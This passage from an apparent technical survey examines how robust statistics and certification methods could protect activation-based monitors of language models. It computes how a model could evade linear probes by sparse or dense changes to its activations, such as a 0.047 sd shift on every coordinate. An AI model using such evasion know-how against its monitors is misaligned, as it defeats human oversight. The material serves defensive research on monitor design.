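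Whitening leaves the overall distance unchanged but can make checks on individual whitened entries unreliable. A large deviation in one coordinate can become small deviations in many entries, and the entry that raises a flag may not correspond to the coordinate that changed. The designer should therefore check the coordinates before whitening. Separately, any corrupted cells in the reference set distort Σ, and with it the whitening.

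### Predicting each cell from the others

Checking each coordinate against its own average misses cells that are unusual only given the other coordinates in the row. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (sd) of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. An activation has the values 1.5 and −1.5, neither of which is unusual by itself. Given the first value, the second is expected to be 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425, with an sd of √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.312. The actual value is 2.925 lower, or 9.4 sd from its prediction.

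The pair contributes 90 to D² instead of the usual 2, which is too little to stand out among 4,096 coordinates. Checking prediction errors against the 4.7 sd limit would easily flag it.

These two coordinates alone cannot show which one is wrong, because the first is also 9.4 sd from the value that the second predicts. A third coordinate that correlates with both would reveal which one is wrong, so this is a rare case in which more dimensions make a problem easier.

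Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2016), in *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, built a method on this idea, called DetectDeviatingCells. It has eight steps:

1. Standardise each column with a robust centre and spread, which extreme values barely affect.
2. Set aside every cell more than 2.576 sd from its centre, a limit that 1% of clean normal cells exceed.
3. Compute a robust correlation for each pair of columns from the remaining cells. For pairs correlated at 0.5 or more (ignoring sign), also fit a robust line that predicts one column from the other.
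4. Predict each cell by averaging the predictions from all its correlated columns, with more weight on the stronger correlations. The cell's own value also enters the average, unless step 2 set it aside.
5. Rescale the predictions, because averaging pulls them towards zero.
6. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, divide by the typical size of such errors in that column, and flag the cell if the result exceeds 2.576. Replace flagged cells with their predictions.
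7. Flag a whole row if its prediction errors are unusually large overall.
8. Convert everything back to the original units.

For the pair above, the method gives an error of about 9.5 sd, almost the same as the direct calculation, even though it uses the suspect value to help predict that same value.

Using pairs of columns instead of a regression on all the others limits the damage from bad predictors. If 10% of cells are bad, a pair is clean 81% of the time, while a set of 20 cells is clean only 12% of the time. A bad cell that step 2 misses is also at most 2.576 sd from its centre and affects only one term of the average.

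Step 7 deliberately gives little weight to a row's most extreme cells, because Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche did not want one bad cell to get a whole row flagged. A sparse evasion would therefore rarely trigger the row flag. The monitor would have to use the cell flags from step 6, with a higher limit, because the limit of 2.576 sd would flag about 41 cells in every clean activation. The method also compares a coordinate only with its own column if no other coordinate meets the minimum correlation of 0.5, although hundreds of weaker correlations might together predict the coordinate well.

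### Estimating the covariance while switching off bad cells

CellMCD, the estimator that Raymaekers and Rousseeuw introduce in the paper of that name, uses all the correlations together. It has to solve a circular problem: finding the bad cells requires a good covariance matrix, and estimating the covariance matrix requires knowing which cells are bad. CellMCD does both with one objective. It chooses an average μ, a covariance matrix Σ and a set of flagged cells to minimise

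Σᵢ [ ln|Σ⁽ⁱ⁾| + d⁽ⁱ⁾ ln 2π + D²⁽ⁱ⁾ ] + Σⱼ qⱼ × (number of flagged cells in column j).

The first sum runs over rows. The superscript (i) means that only the unflagged cells of row i count, so d⁽ⁱ⁾ is the number of those cells, Σ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of the covariance matrix for them, and D²⁽ⁱ⁾ is their squared Mahalanobis distance. The bracket is small when those cells fit a normal distribution with the chosen μ and Σ. Flagging cells that fit poorly could always improve the fit, so the second sum adds a penalty qⱼ for each flagged cell.

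By default, at least 75% of the cells in each column must also stay unflagged. The variance in every direction must be at least a small positive number, which keeps the matrix invertible.

From a robust starting estimate, the algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it holds μ and Σ fixed and goes through the table column by column, predicting each cell from the row's other unflagged cells. It flags a cell if keeping it would add more than the penalty qⱼ to the objective, but always keeps at least the best-fitting 75% of cells in each column. The default penalties correspond roughly to the usual cutoff of 2.576 standard deviations from the prediction. In the second step, it holds the flags fixed, replaces flagged cells with their expected values, and re-estimates μ and Σ, allowing for the uncertainty in the replaced values. Neither step can raise the objective, so the process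 converges, though possibly to a local minimum.

With the default setting, an adversary must corrupt just over 25% of the cells in some column to make the average or the largest variance arbitrarily wrong. With the ordinary covariance matrix, one sufficiently large cell can make a variance arbitrarily large.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw also tried the method on a table of 11 measurements for 295 cars. The table listed the Chevrolet Volt at 86 horsepower, more than 8 standard deviations below the predicted value. They looked up the real figure, which was 149. The table was popular among statisticians, but as far as Raymaekers and Rousseeuw knew, nobody had noticed the error.

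### How redundancy limits an adversary

The independent-cell model assumes that cells are corrupted at random, but a deliberate adversary has no reason to choose them at random. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who inspects the data first and may then replace a share α of all the cells, wherever this does the most harm.

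Suppose an adversary corrupts a fraction α of the cells in a dataset with d coordinates per row. If the original data are normally distributed and no coordinate is an exact linear combination of the others, even the best estimate of the mean can be off by a Mahalanobis distance proportional to αd. Once αd reaches 1/2, the adversary can corrupt one cell in each of half the rows, and the error can be arbitrarily large. With 4,096 coordinates, that takes 0.012% of the cells.

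Redundancy among coordinates greatly reduces the harm from corruption. For example, if a corrupted coordinate has an exact copy elsewhere, you can restore it. Liu and colleagues consider clean rows of the form x = Az, where z has only r entries, so the clean rows lie in an r-dimensional subspace. They define m as the smallest number of coordinates you can delete so that the rest no longer determine z. It is 1 if some coordinate carries information that the others don't, d if all coordinates are copies of one number, and d − r + 1 for almost every matrix A. The best possible error is then proportional to αd/m. With r = 1,000 and d = 4,096, m is typically 3,097, so the error is about 3,000 times smaller than without the structure.

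An estimator only gets this benefit if it uses the structure. Liu and colleagues use it to repair the rows before estimating the mean. When cells are missing and A is known, the repair only requires solving linear equations. When an adversary has replaced cells with false values, exact repair is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. For this case, they offer a randomised approximation that repeatedly picks r coordinates, solves for z and keeps the answer that agrees with the most cells. Their experiments on real data cover only missing cells. On three of five public datasets, repairing first always beat taking the mean or median of each column, and on the other two it cut the error by up to half when few cells were missing.

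Any two different points in the subspace differ in at least m coordinates. This also limits changes to a single activation, which Liu and colleagues don't discuss. If normal activations lay exactly in a known 1,000-dimensional subspace of this kind, a model that changed fewer than 3,097 coordinates would leave the subspace, and a simple check could catch it. Real activations are noisy and at best lie close to a subspace, so a small departure could pass as noise. Still, this is the strongest reason in robust statistics to doubt that sparse evasion is easy. If coordinates depend on each other, changing only a few produces a combination that doesn't normally occur.

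### From reference data to a running monitor

Breakdown values measure how much corruption it takes to ruin the estimates of μ and Σ. They matter if the reference set contains bad cells, for instance from hardware faults. If it contains a few conversations in which the model misbehaved, the contamination is probably casewise, since a difference in behaviour tends to change nearly every coordinate. A casewise method can handle that as long as most rows are clean.

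Cellwise methods could even do harm here. A few coordinates normally take extreme values, which these methods may treat as errors and leave out. The resulting monitor would raise a false alarm whenever those values recurred.

A running monitor has a different task. It already has μ and Σ, and scores one new activation at a time, so the only evidence that a cell is wrong comes from the other cells in the same row. The closest match is cellHandler, which Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance*, designed for exactly this situation. Given a covariance matrix and one row x, it looks for a correction δ that makes

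‖Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ − δ)‖² + λ(|δ₁| + … + |δ_d|)

small. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the corrected row. The second penalises the total distance that the cells move, which keeps most corrections at zero. (The full method reduces the penalty for cells that are obviously extreme, so that it finds them early.) Lowering λ brings in suspect cells one after another, and cellHandler flags those whose correction reduces the squared distance by more than about 6.6, the value that clean normal data exceed 1% of the time. In a simulation with 20 columns and 20% bad cells, it found more of the bad cells than three earlier methods, including DetectDeviatingCells, though when the bad values were large it also flagged more good cells than some of them.

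A designer who mainly wants an alarm could use a version that takes less computation. The standardized error in predicting cell j from all the others is entry j of Σ⁻¹(x − μ) divided by the square root of the jth diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. For 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 17 million multiplications per token, or 0.2% of what a model with 8 billion parameters already performs. But several altered cells can distort one another's predictions, which is why cellHandler proceeds one cell at a time.

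This check might catch the change that evaded every monitor in the worked example, where ten heavily weighted coordinates each move by 1.34 sd. If other coordinates predict each of the ten as well as in the two-coordinate example, and the model leaves those others alone, each move amounts to 4.3 sd of prediction error. Each cell then exceeds the 4.7 sd limit about a third of the time, so at least one of the ten nearly always exceeds it. This assumes the cells started close to their predicted values. If the flagged behaviour had raised only the ten heavy coordinates, lowering them would bring them back towards their predicted values, and the check would find nothing. The check works when the behaviour also changes coordinates that the probe doesn't weight heavily.

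A model could respond by also moving the correlated coordinates, but it would then need a larger budget k. Cellwise methods still can't detect the change spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, because each moves by only 0.047 sd.

A monitor could repair suspect cells and then apply its probe, instead of raising an alarm. Hubert and colleagues describe a regression method, cellLTS, that replaces a cell in a new row before making its prediction if the cell is far from the value predicted from the other cells. They also cite a similar rule for discriminant analysis, a classical way to fit a linear classifier. If a model moved one heavily weighted coordinate of the concentrated probe by 13.4 sd, replacing that coordinate with its average would undo nearly all of the reduction in the score, leaving it about 2.7 above the threshold. Truncated classifiers, which drop the most extreme terms of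 the weighted sum, are meant to have a similar effect without predicting replacement values. But repair also discards useful evidence, since a coordinate 13 sd from normal is itself a good reason to raise an alarm.

### Whether the methods scale to thousands of coordinates

Hubert and colleagues say that most cellwise covariance estimators are practical only up to about 20 dimensions. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw report that cellMCD took 1.3 seconds on 1,000 rows with 20 columns and 25 seconds with 50. If the time kept growing at that rate, 4,096 columns would take about a year. They ran it in R, and faster code would help, but cellMCD also requires at least five rows per column, or 20,480 activations for 4,096 columns.

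Methods that avoid a full covariance matrix can handle more columns. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche ran DetectDeviatingCells on 180 glass samples measured at 750 wavelengths in about a minute on a laptop. Above roughly 1,000 columns, they predict each column only from those most correlated with it. MacroPCA, which fits a low-dimensional subspace while allowing for bad cells and bad rows, took 14 seconds on 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. For the largest case in the review, with 921,600 columns, the analysts used wrapping, a transformation that limits the influence of extreme values in each column, and then looked for the main directions of variation.

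Computation is therefore no longer the obstacle at 4,096 coordinates, provided the designer accepts an approximation to the full covariance matrix. Hubert and colleagues list applications in epidemiology, genetics, geochemistry and archaeology, but none to neural network activations. How much these methods would help a monitor depends on how well a language model's coordinates predict one another.

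## Theorems and certificates for classifiers when k inputs can be changed

Dropping the most extreme terms of a probe's weighted sum protects the probe without requiring a guess at the original values of altered coordinates. For a simple model of the data, learning theorists have worked out how many changed inputs this method can tolerate and how many would defeat any classifier. Other researchers have built classifiers that issue a certificate with each answer, proving that changing k or fewer inputs could not have changed that answer. In most of this work, the adversary can set the chosen inputs to any value.

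### A two-class model where one coordinate is enough

*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) assumes that each input x belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Within each class, x is normally distributed with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. An adversary sees x and y, then replaces up to k coordinates of x. A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs for which some permitted replacement produces the wrong answer.

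Suppose first that the coordinates are independent, and let νᵢ be the mean of coordinate i divided by its standard deviation. This ratio measures how well the coordinate separates the classes. Delgosha and colleagues scale the problem so that the vector ν has length 1. Without an adversary, the best classifier is linear and, at this scale, errs 15.9% of the time.

As the earlier calculation showed, an adversary that can set one coordinate to any value can defeat a linear classifier. Delgosha and colleagues give the robust error of any linear classifier as 1/2, but by their own definition that is true only of one that ignores its input. A linear classifier with any nonzero weight is wrong every time. They also cite an earlier result that ReLU networks fail in this setting, which would include the small nonlinear probes that some monitors use.

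### Truncating the sum

Their own classifier, FilTrun, has two steps. Filtration discards a fixed set of coordinates. Truncation then computes wᵢxᵢ for each remaining coordinate, drops the k largest and k smallest of these terms, and sums the rest.

The seven terms 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 add up to 3.2. Truncation with k = 1 drops the largest and smallest terms, which leaves 2.4. If an adversary changes the 1.2 to −1,000, truncation drops the −1,000 and the 1.0, which is now the largest term, and the score is 1.0. The ordinary sum would be −998.

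An adversary who can change k coordinates lowers the score most by making the k largest terms smaller than all the others. Truncation then removes those k terms from the bottom and the next k largest from the top, so the truncated score never falls below the sum of all the original terms except the 2k largest. A monitor can compute this sum for every activation, and if it exceeds the threshold, no change to k coordinates can remove the flag.

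The even probe in the earlier example has 4,096 independent coordinates and equal weights. An activation 3 units above its threshold typically stays flagged after any changes to 39 coordinates. The ordinary probe with the same weights can stop flagging it after a single coordinate moves by 192 standard deviations.

The published proof uses a simpler and looser bound. Delgosha and colleagues call the largest original term M. After k replacements, truncation drops any term larger than M, so every remaining term is at most M. They then show that the truncated score of the altered input differs from the full score of the original by at most 8kM. In the same example, this bound guarantees robustness to only about six changes.

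### The threshold near √d

When all coordinates are equally informative, each νᵢ is 1/√d. The theorem then says that the best achievable robust error is at most

1/√(2 ln d) + Φ̄(1 − 16k√(2 ln d)/√d),

where Φ̄(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If d grows while k stays well below √d, the first term and the penalty inside the brackets both shrink towards zero. The error then approaches 15.9%, as if there were no adversary.

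Delgosha and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction by describing an adversary that erases the information about the class. Where a coordinate's value favours the true class, the adversary keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two classes' densities at that point, and otherwise replaces it with a random number. The coordinates then have the same distribution in both classes, so they are useless to any classifier. If all d coordinates are equally informative, each is replaced with a probability of about 0.8/√d, which makes about 0.8√d replacements in total. The theorem allows √d ln d changes to leave a margin. Apart from logarithmic factors, √d is therefore a sharp threshold at which the adversary goes from achieving almost nothing to reducing every classifier to guessing.

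The theorem doesn't guarantee that a monitor with 4,096 coordinates can withstand even one change, let alone √d = 64. At k = 1, the penalty 16√(2 ln d)/√d is already 1.02, and the bound on the error is 75%, which is worse than guessing. Even with a million coordinates, the bound would be too weak to guarantee anything at k = 10. The theorem can guide design, but it doesn't certify robustness at the size of a real activation.

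With d = 4,096, the adversary in this argument replaces 51 coordinates on average and almost never more than 75, so no classifier in this model can withstand 75 changes.

The two classes in the model overlap heavily, and a good probe separates its classes better. In the earlier example, the flagged activation scored about 5.3 sd above the average for ordinary text. If flagged activations are ordinary ones shifted along the probe's direction, an adversary of the same kind could make a flagged activation statistically identical to ordinary text by replacing about 136 of its 4,096 coordinates with unremarkable values. No monitor could detect this from the activation alone. This takes fewer coordinates than the roughly 170 equal moves in that example because this adversary picks coordinates according to their current values.

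This depends on the coordinates being independent. When they are correlated, the budget in the lower bound is larger by a factor of 1/√ζ, where ζ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If some coordinates nearly determine others, ζ is close to zero and the bound applies only to a very large budget. That fits Liu and colleagues' finding that redundancy limits an adversary. But the upper and lower bounds no longer match when coordinates are correlated, and the paper left open which classifier is best in that case.

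### Why a classifier might discard its best coordinate

In a second example, Delgosha and colleagues make one coordinate more informative than the rest, so an adversary also gains the most by changing it. Its mean is d^(−1/3), while the others have means of about d^(−1/2). At d = 4,096, these are 1/16 and roughly 1/64. Their proof covers budgets up to about d^(1/3), or 16, if the classifier keeps the strong coordinate, and up to about d^(1/2), or 64, if it discards that coordinate. These limits are growth rates, so 16 and 64 show only the proportion between them.

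Part of this gap comes from the method of proof. The 8kM bound counts every lost term as if it were as large as the largest, so one strong coordinate raises the amount counted for all of them. In an exact count, that coordinate would add at most its own term to the total.

Filtration matters more when strong coordinates hold much of the signal, as in the concentrated probe, where ten coordinates hold half of the squared weight. FilTrun could discard all ten and rescale the threshold for the remaining 4,086. The typical flagged activation would then be 1.44 sd above the threshold instead of 3, and would stay flagged after about 16 changes of any size. Truncation alone would provide much of this protection, since the terms it drops usually include the heavy ones.

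With this protection, recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 99.9% to about 93% even when nobody tries to evade the monitor, assuming the scores of bad cases vary around that typical value with an sd of 1. Evasion by a change spread over all coordinates also becomes easier, because the shortest such change now has to cover 1.44 sd instead of 3.

A general rule for independent coordinates is to discard them, starting with the most informative, until the discarded values of |νᵢ| add up to about k. If the discarded coordinates hold a share s of the squared signal, the error is close to Φ̄(√(1 − s)), and for large d no classifier does noticeably better.

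Some distributions of signal have no threshold. In a third example, the coordinates form blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each block holds an equal share of the squared signal. The best achievable error then rises smoothly with the budget k. When k is d^(1/4), which is 8 for 4,096 coordinates, the error tends to 24% instead of 15.9%. A monitor designer therefore has to know how a behaviour's signal is spread over the coordinates before using √d as a threshold.

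### Other kinds of noise, and neural networks

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extends the result from normal noise to noise from any known, sufficiently smooth distribution. Each coordinate is a small class-dependent mean plus noise. The classifier replaces each term wᵢxᵢ with the logarithm of how many times likelier the value is under one class than under the other, then truncates as before. The threshold is again √d. The coordinates must be independent and share the same noise distribution. Real activations, in which a few coordinates take extreme values, satisfy neither condition.

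In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) replaced the weighted sums in a neural network's first layer with truncated ones, so that a corrupted input would have little effect on later layers. They trained the network partly on altered images that it had misclassified. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and let altered pixels go far outside the normal range.

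After three pixels were changed, the truncated network, which dropped ten terms at each end, classified 93% of digits correctly, while an ordinary five-layer network with the same training got every digit wrong. The truncated network's accuracy fell to 82% after five changed pixels and 59% after eight. On unaltered digits its accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 99.3% for an ordinary network without the extra training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, truncation raised accuracy after eight changed pixels from 26% to 53%.

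These results come from a search for damaging changes, which may have missed the worst ones. When the search could change eight pixels, accuracy was 86% with 300 attempts per digit and 59% with 5,000. A longer search would presumably lower it further. Later training methods have improved on such results without certifying them. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 61 to 66% accuracy for image classifiers when 20 pixels can change.

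Training can also replace filtration. Choosing the best set of coordinates to discard takes a lot of computation, but a classifier that learns its weights from altered examples can give exposed coordinates a weight of zero. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, prove that with enough data, the weights learned this way perform almost as well against the adversary as the best possible weights for a truncated sum. The proof holds for any distribution of the data, including correlated coordinates, but the guarantee requires a lot of data. With d = 4,096, k = 10 and 206,000 training activations, the main term of the bound is 1.6 times an unspecified constant. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if that constant is below about 0.6. The theorem also assumes that training finds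 the worst change to every example.

### Certificates from votes

A different way to limit the influence of each coordinate is to hold a vote among classifiers that each see only some of them. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, show a classifier many copies of an image, each with all but a few randomly chosen pixels blanked out, and take the most common answer. If each copy keeps e of the d pixels, the chance that it contains at least one of k altered pixels is

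Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e)/C(d, e),

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e items from n. All other copies are exactly as they were, so the adversary can change the winning answer's share of the vote by at most Δ. If that share exceeds 1/2 + Δ, the answer is safe.

If each copy of a 4,096-coordinate activation showed 40 coordinates, altering ten coordinates would affect 9.4% of the copies, and a flag would need 59.4% of the votes to be guaranteed. With 100 coordinates visible, it would need 72%. Showing more coordinates makes each vote more accurate but also lets the adversary affect more votes.

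Levine and Feizi's results on images are now mainly of historical interest, but they give an idea of how much accuracy is lost and how much computation is needed. On MNIST, with 45 pixels visible, they certified at least half of the test digits against any change to eight pixels, with an accuracy of 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was seven pixels, and accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the median was 16 pixels out of about 50,000, and accuracy fell from 76% to 61%. Each certificate took about 11,000 evaluations of the classifier and held with 95% confidence, because the vote shares were estimated from a random sample.

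Feature partition aggregation does not rely on randomness. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the inputs into non-overlapping groups, train a separate classifier on each, and predict the class with the most votes. Each input affects only one classifier, so changing it can move at most one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The prediction is safe against any k changes if k is at most half the gap, less a small adjustment for ties.

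On CIFAR-10, the ensembles reached a median certificate of 13 pixels with 62% accuracy. At ten pixels, their accuracy was 75%, compared with 65% for an improved version of randomized ablation. Certifying an answer took one evaluation of each of 115 small networks, while ablation used up to 100,000 evaluations.

The certificate also covers corrupted training data. If an adversary corrupts the same input in every training example, only the classifier that reads that input is affected. For a monitor, this would protect against a coordinate that is wrong throughout the reference set, where row-by-row methods have no clean rows to rely on.

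Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend dividing the inputs into groups that carry equal information, so that every classifier can predict well. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, and spacing each group's pixels regularly across the image, instead of choosing them at random, increased the share of CIFAR-10 images certified by up to 15.6 percentage points. Any division loses information, because no classifier can use a relationship between inputs in different groups.

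### A monitor made of 41 probes

Suppose a designer divides 4,096 coordinates into 41 groups of about 100, trains a linear probe on each group, and flags an activation when a majority of the probes, at least 21, vote to flag it. Each coordinate affects only one probe, so changing it by any amount can flip only one vote. If 35 probes vote to flag an activation, at least 21 still will after any 14 coordinates are changed, so the flag stays. Changing a fifteenth could remove it.

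To get 35 votes at a 1% false-positive rate, the behaviour would have to raise the full probe's score by about 9.7 sd. In the even example, it raises that score by 5.3 sd, and a probe that sees one forty-first of the coordinates gets a rise of only 5.3/√41 = 0.83 sd. The monitor's false-positive rate stays at 1% if each small probe flags about a third of harmless activations. On a typical bad case, about 27 of the 41 small probes then vote to flag, so the monitor can withstand six changes.

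There can be as many groups as coordinates. Each coordinate then votes according to whether it is above or below its average. The table compares this design with the others, again for 4,096 independent and equally informative coordinates and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Changes a typical bad case can withstand | Recall before any change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0 | 99.9% |
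| Truncated sum | about 39 | 99.9% |
| Majority of 41 probes | about 6 | 98% |
| One vote per coordinate | about 61 | 97% |

The finest division would have less of an advantage with real coordinates than in this example. If most coordinates contain almost no information about the behaviour, their individual votes are noise, and a fine division works only when small groups carry enough signal.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how independent the votes are. Probes trained on the same examples will often make the same mistakes. In the worst case, 41 probes that each flag a third of harmless activations could produce a false majority on well over half of them. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% whatever the dependence, each probe could flag only 0.5% of harmless activations, and would then catch about 4% of bad ones in the example. In practice, a designer would measure how many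 votes harmless activations receive and use that to set the number required for a flag. Requiring more votes means that fewer changes are needed to remove a flag.

The certificate's main weakness is that it counts altered coordinates at the point where the probes read them. A model that has learned to compute something different in an earlier layer will normally alter nearly all the coordinates the probes read, and so affect all 41 groups. The change can be small. Moving every coordinate by 0.047 sd, which was enough to get past the ordinary probe, lowers each small probe's score by 0.47 sd and the typical number of votes from 27 to 19, which isn't a majority. Truncation also fails, because no term stands out, and so does the one-vote-per-coordinate design.

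The certificates therefore apply when an experimenter overwrites a few stored values, or when a hardware fault occurs after the last layer that the monitor depends on. They would apply to a trained model only if training had somehow confined the change in its activations to k coordinates at the monitored layer.

### Later certificates

More recent work has extended certificates to other kinds of input and made some of them tighter. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) checks an existing image network directly, without a vote. Checking every possible set of changed inputs separately would be impractical, since there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten coordinates from 4,096. Its verifier, CoVerD, instead picks larger sets that together contain every small one, and proves for each that no change within a permitted range can alter the network's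 answer.

Voting can also give a stronger guarantee than the basic count suggests, because the count assumes that one change always flips one vote, and some voters may need several. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changes each voter needs, then finds the fewest changes that alter the outcome. It covers false labels in the training data, but the idea should carry over to a monitor that limits how far each coordinate can move. If no coordinate may go beyond 4.7 sd from its average, flipping one of the 41 probes will often take two changes instead of one.

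*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) ranks inputs by their importance to the result of a vote among classifiers that each see a random subset of the inputs. If an adversary changes the result by altering at most a given number of inputs, the method guarantees that some minimum number of the altered inputs appear near the top of the ranking. The adversary can influence only the classifiers that see an altered input, so the altered inputs must matter a great deal to the new result.

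Most such certificates for language models cover changes to text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to detect harmful requests, repeated the check on randomly altered copies of each request, and certified the result against changes to about two tokens on average. Changing two tokens can change every coordinate of an activation, so this certificate covers different attacks from one that limits the number of changed coordinates.

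A certificate on features would be closer to the sparse-autoencoder case. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies classifiers that convert an image to a list of human-readable concepts and classify it from that list. It flips concepts at random, takes a vote over the resulting classifications, and certifies how many flips can be made without changing the answer. More random flipping can increase the certified number but lower accuracy, as with pixels.

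The certificate closest to a latent-space monitor in use measures the length of a change rather than the number of coordinates changed. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) places monitors at several layers and flags an input if at least Γ of them flag it. For each layer, it computes the length of the shortest change that would alter that monitor's decision. A change to a harmless input cannot cause a false flag if it is shorter than the Γ-th smallest of these lengths. This length is only a lower bound on the change needed for a false flag, because a single change of that length may not alter all Γ decisions at once. The paper incorrectly describes it as the exact limit. The same reasoning applies to evasion, with Γ replaced by the number of flags that must be removed.

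Such a certificate covers both sparse and dense changes, which is an advantage over certificates that only limit how many inputs change. But for a single linear probe, the certified length is the margin, and the dense change of 0.047 standard deviations per coordinate is already that long.

### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

A designer might try only to detect altered activations, not to classify them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that this helps less than it appears to. The paper defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. A detector is robust up to distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr uses any such detector to construct a classifier that never rejects and is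 robust up to ε/2.

If the detector accepts the altered input, the classifier gives the detector's answer. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for that input. The search always succeeds, because the original input lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and every answer the detector gives within that distance is correct.

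This holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of changed coordinates. So if a probe combined with an anomaly check always either answers correctly or raises an alarm when up to 20 coordinates are changed, then some classifier can answer correctly, without alarms, when up to 10 are changed. That classifier would be computationally infeasible to run because it has to search every way of changing 10 coordinates, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

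Conversely, a classifier robust to ε/2 gives an equally inefficient detector robust to ε. Letting a monitor reject inputs therefore at most doubles the number of changes it can withstand, unless unlimited computation can make classifiers much more robust than they are now. Tramèr found no evidence that it can, since the best robust classifiers of the time seemed to be limited by data rather than computing power.

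The theorem is most useful for checking strong claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes up to a length of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that length. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only on a fixed set of altered images, not on changes designed to evade the detector, and later tests broke many of them.

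The results that researchers had proved were consistent with the theorem. The best certified detector had 37% accuracy at a given distance, and the best certified classifier had 39% at half that distance.

The same check works for sparse changes. If someone reported a detector with 90% accuracy when any 40 pixels of an image can change, that would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy when any 20 can change. The 2025 training methods reached 61 to 66% at 20 pixels. Similarly, a claim that a monitor catches any change to 100 coordinates should raise the question of whether a probe on the same activations could still classify them correctly after 50 coordinates change.

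## Measurements: how concepts and variance are spread over dimensions

In the worked examples, every coordinate varied by the same amount, and the probe's weights were either even or very concentrated. In trained models, variance is often concentrated in very few coordinates, while information about concepts usually spreads over many. The two need separate treatment because a coordinate can vary enormously and still reveal almost nothing about the behaviour being monitored.

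### Coordinates with extreme values

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split the cosine similarity of two activations (the cosine of the angle between them) into one term per coordinate, for four language models with 768 coordinates each. In later layers, one to three "rogue dimensions" usually contributed most of the total. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6%. In XLNet's final layer, the largest contributor averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. A few coordinates also dominated Euclidean distance.

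These coordinates had much less influence on the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed them. Their values depended largely on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text.

Newer models have larger outliers, which researchers call massive activations. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. The largest they found was about 9,178 in Qwen2.5-7B and about 300 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both were on the first token, and in each model the extremes stayed in the same few coordinates whatever the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where the extreme values appear at one layer, on the first token, and the residual stream then carries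 them forward.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured peak activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a tenth of what Raman and colleagues found. The difference probably arises because Li and Subramani recorded activations only at words. Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker before the text, and the extreme values fall on that marker. Qwen's tokenizer adds no marker, so the extreme values fall on the first word. A monitor that scores the first token may therefore receive values hundreds of times larger than one that skips it.

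### How many directions hold the variance

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much variance each accounts for. Li and Subramani counted how many of these directions are needed to account for a given share of the variance. The table gives their counts for the middle layer of six models.

| Model | Coordinates | Components for 50% | Components for 90% |
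|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 |

A few unusual tokens can produce figures like those in this table. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 8,000 on 1% of the sampled tokens and is near zero on the rest, while the remaining 1,535 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 2. The extreme coordinate has a variance of about 634,000, and the others total 6,140. One component therefore holds 99% of the variance, even though on 99% of tokens the variance is spread evenly over the other 1,535 coordinates.

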